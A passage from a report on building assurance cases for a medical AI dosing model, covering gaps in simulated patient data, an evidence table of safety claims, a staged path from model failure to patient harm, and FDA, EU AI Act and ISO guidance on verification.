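Different teams can work on the two parts, but the argument is sound only if the second part delivers the accuracy assumed in the first. The researchers developed only the second part. They supported it with test results, the physiological properties they tried to prove, and an assessment of whether the data were relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

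In their assessment, the researchers found that the simulated data included no elderly patients, nobody over 118 kg and no exercise. They could not tell whether the virtual patients varied in sex or ethnicity. They concluded that the data failed the balance requirement but met the one for patients with frequent hypoglycemia, high glucose and ketoacidosis. The second conclusion is hard to accept because so few samples were outside the normal range. An assurance case lets a reviewer see this judgment and challenge it.

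An assurance case for the combined bound would need at least four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| The property is true for every input in V | The verifier's result for the deployed network | After retraining |
| At most 4% of patients are outside V | Records from the hospital that will use the model | When the patients or instruments change |
| The network fails in at most 0.1% of simulated cases outside V | 3,000 random cases without a failure | After retraining or a change to the simulator |
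| The simulator matches real patients outside V | Comparison with unusual patients' records | When new records disagree with it |

The last claim will usually have the weakest support. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a company that assesses the safety of industrial systems, makes the same point about the bounds from Dietrich and colleagues, which depend on how well the simulator and the assumed operating conditions match reality. DNV argues that a conditional bound is still better evidence than a report that testers found no failures, provided that the assumptions are explicit.

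The case must also cover what happens after the model's output. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) divide the path to patient harm into five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the model's behaviour, the staff's response, the effect on care, and the harm itself. Proofs and simulations of the network mainly address the second stage. In one study they cite, from 16 clinics in Kenya, reviewers found harmful language-model recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final records. The case therefore cannot rely on clinicians to catch nearly all errors. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, investigators found no significant difference in treatment failure and linked no serious adverse events to the system, so errors in the records do not always lead to measurable harm.

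### Regulation and standards

American regulators have more experience with simulation and assurance cases than with proofs about neural networks. Bagheri and colleagues cite 2014 FDA guidance that suggests including an assurance case in an application to sell an infusion pump. In 2023, the FDA published guidance on the credibility of computer simulations in applications for medical devices. According to Balmus and colleagues, the required evidence depends on the simulation's purpose, how much the decision relies on it, and the consequences of a wrong decision. The simulations behind the combined bound would face a demanding review because they provide all the evidence about patients outside V, and a wrong decision could lead to a fatal overdose.

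One of the eight categories of evidence in the guidance is a comparison between a whole virtual population and clinical data, which could support the last claim in the table. The FDA expects the framework to apply to simulated trials but gives no specific advice on creating virtual patients. ICH M15, an international guideline adopted in January 2026, applies similar principles to simulations in drug development.

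In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance for devices that contain AI. It focuses on testing with data that represent the intended patients, including important subgroups, and on monitoring performance after the device is in use.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. Fraunhofer IKS's *What do regulations say about your medical diagnostics algorithm?* summarises the steps in Article 9: identify the foreseeable risks, consider intended use and likely misuse, evaluate data collected after the product is on the market, and adopt suitable measures. Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider set in advance, such as an upper bound on a failure rate. A proof can support such a bound, but the Act does not require a proof.

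Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements take effect in August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028.

The Act's articles are too general to serve as a test plan, so Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has built a "verification tree" that resembles an assurance case. The articles are at the root, and each branch leads to more specific claims and finally to technical tests. A developer describes a project, receives a checklist of the relevant evidence and assigns each item to whoever is responsible.

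ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. A manufacturer could follow it to produce the evidence for the first claim in the table, but the other three claims depend on patient data.
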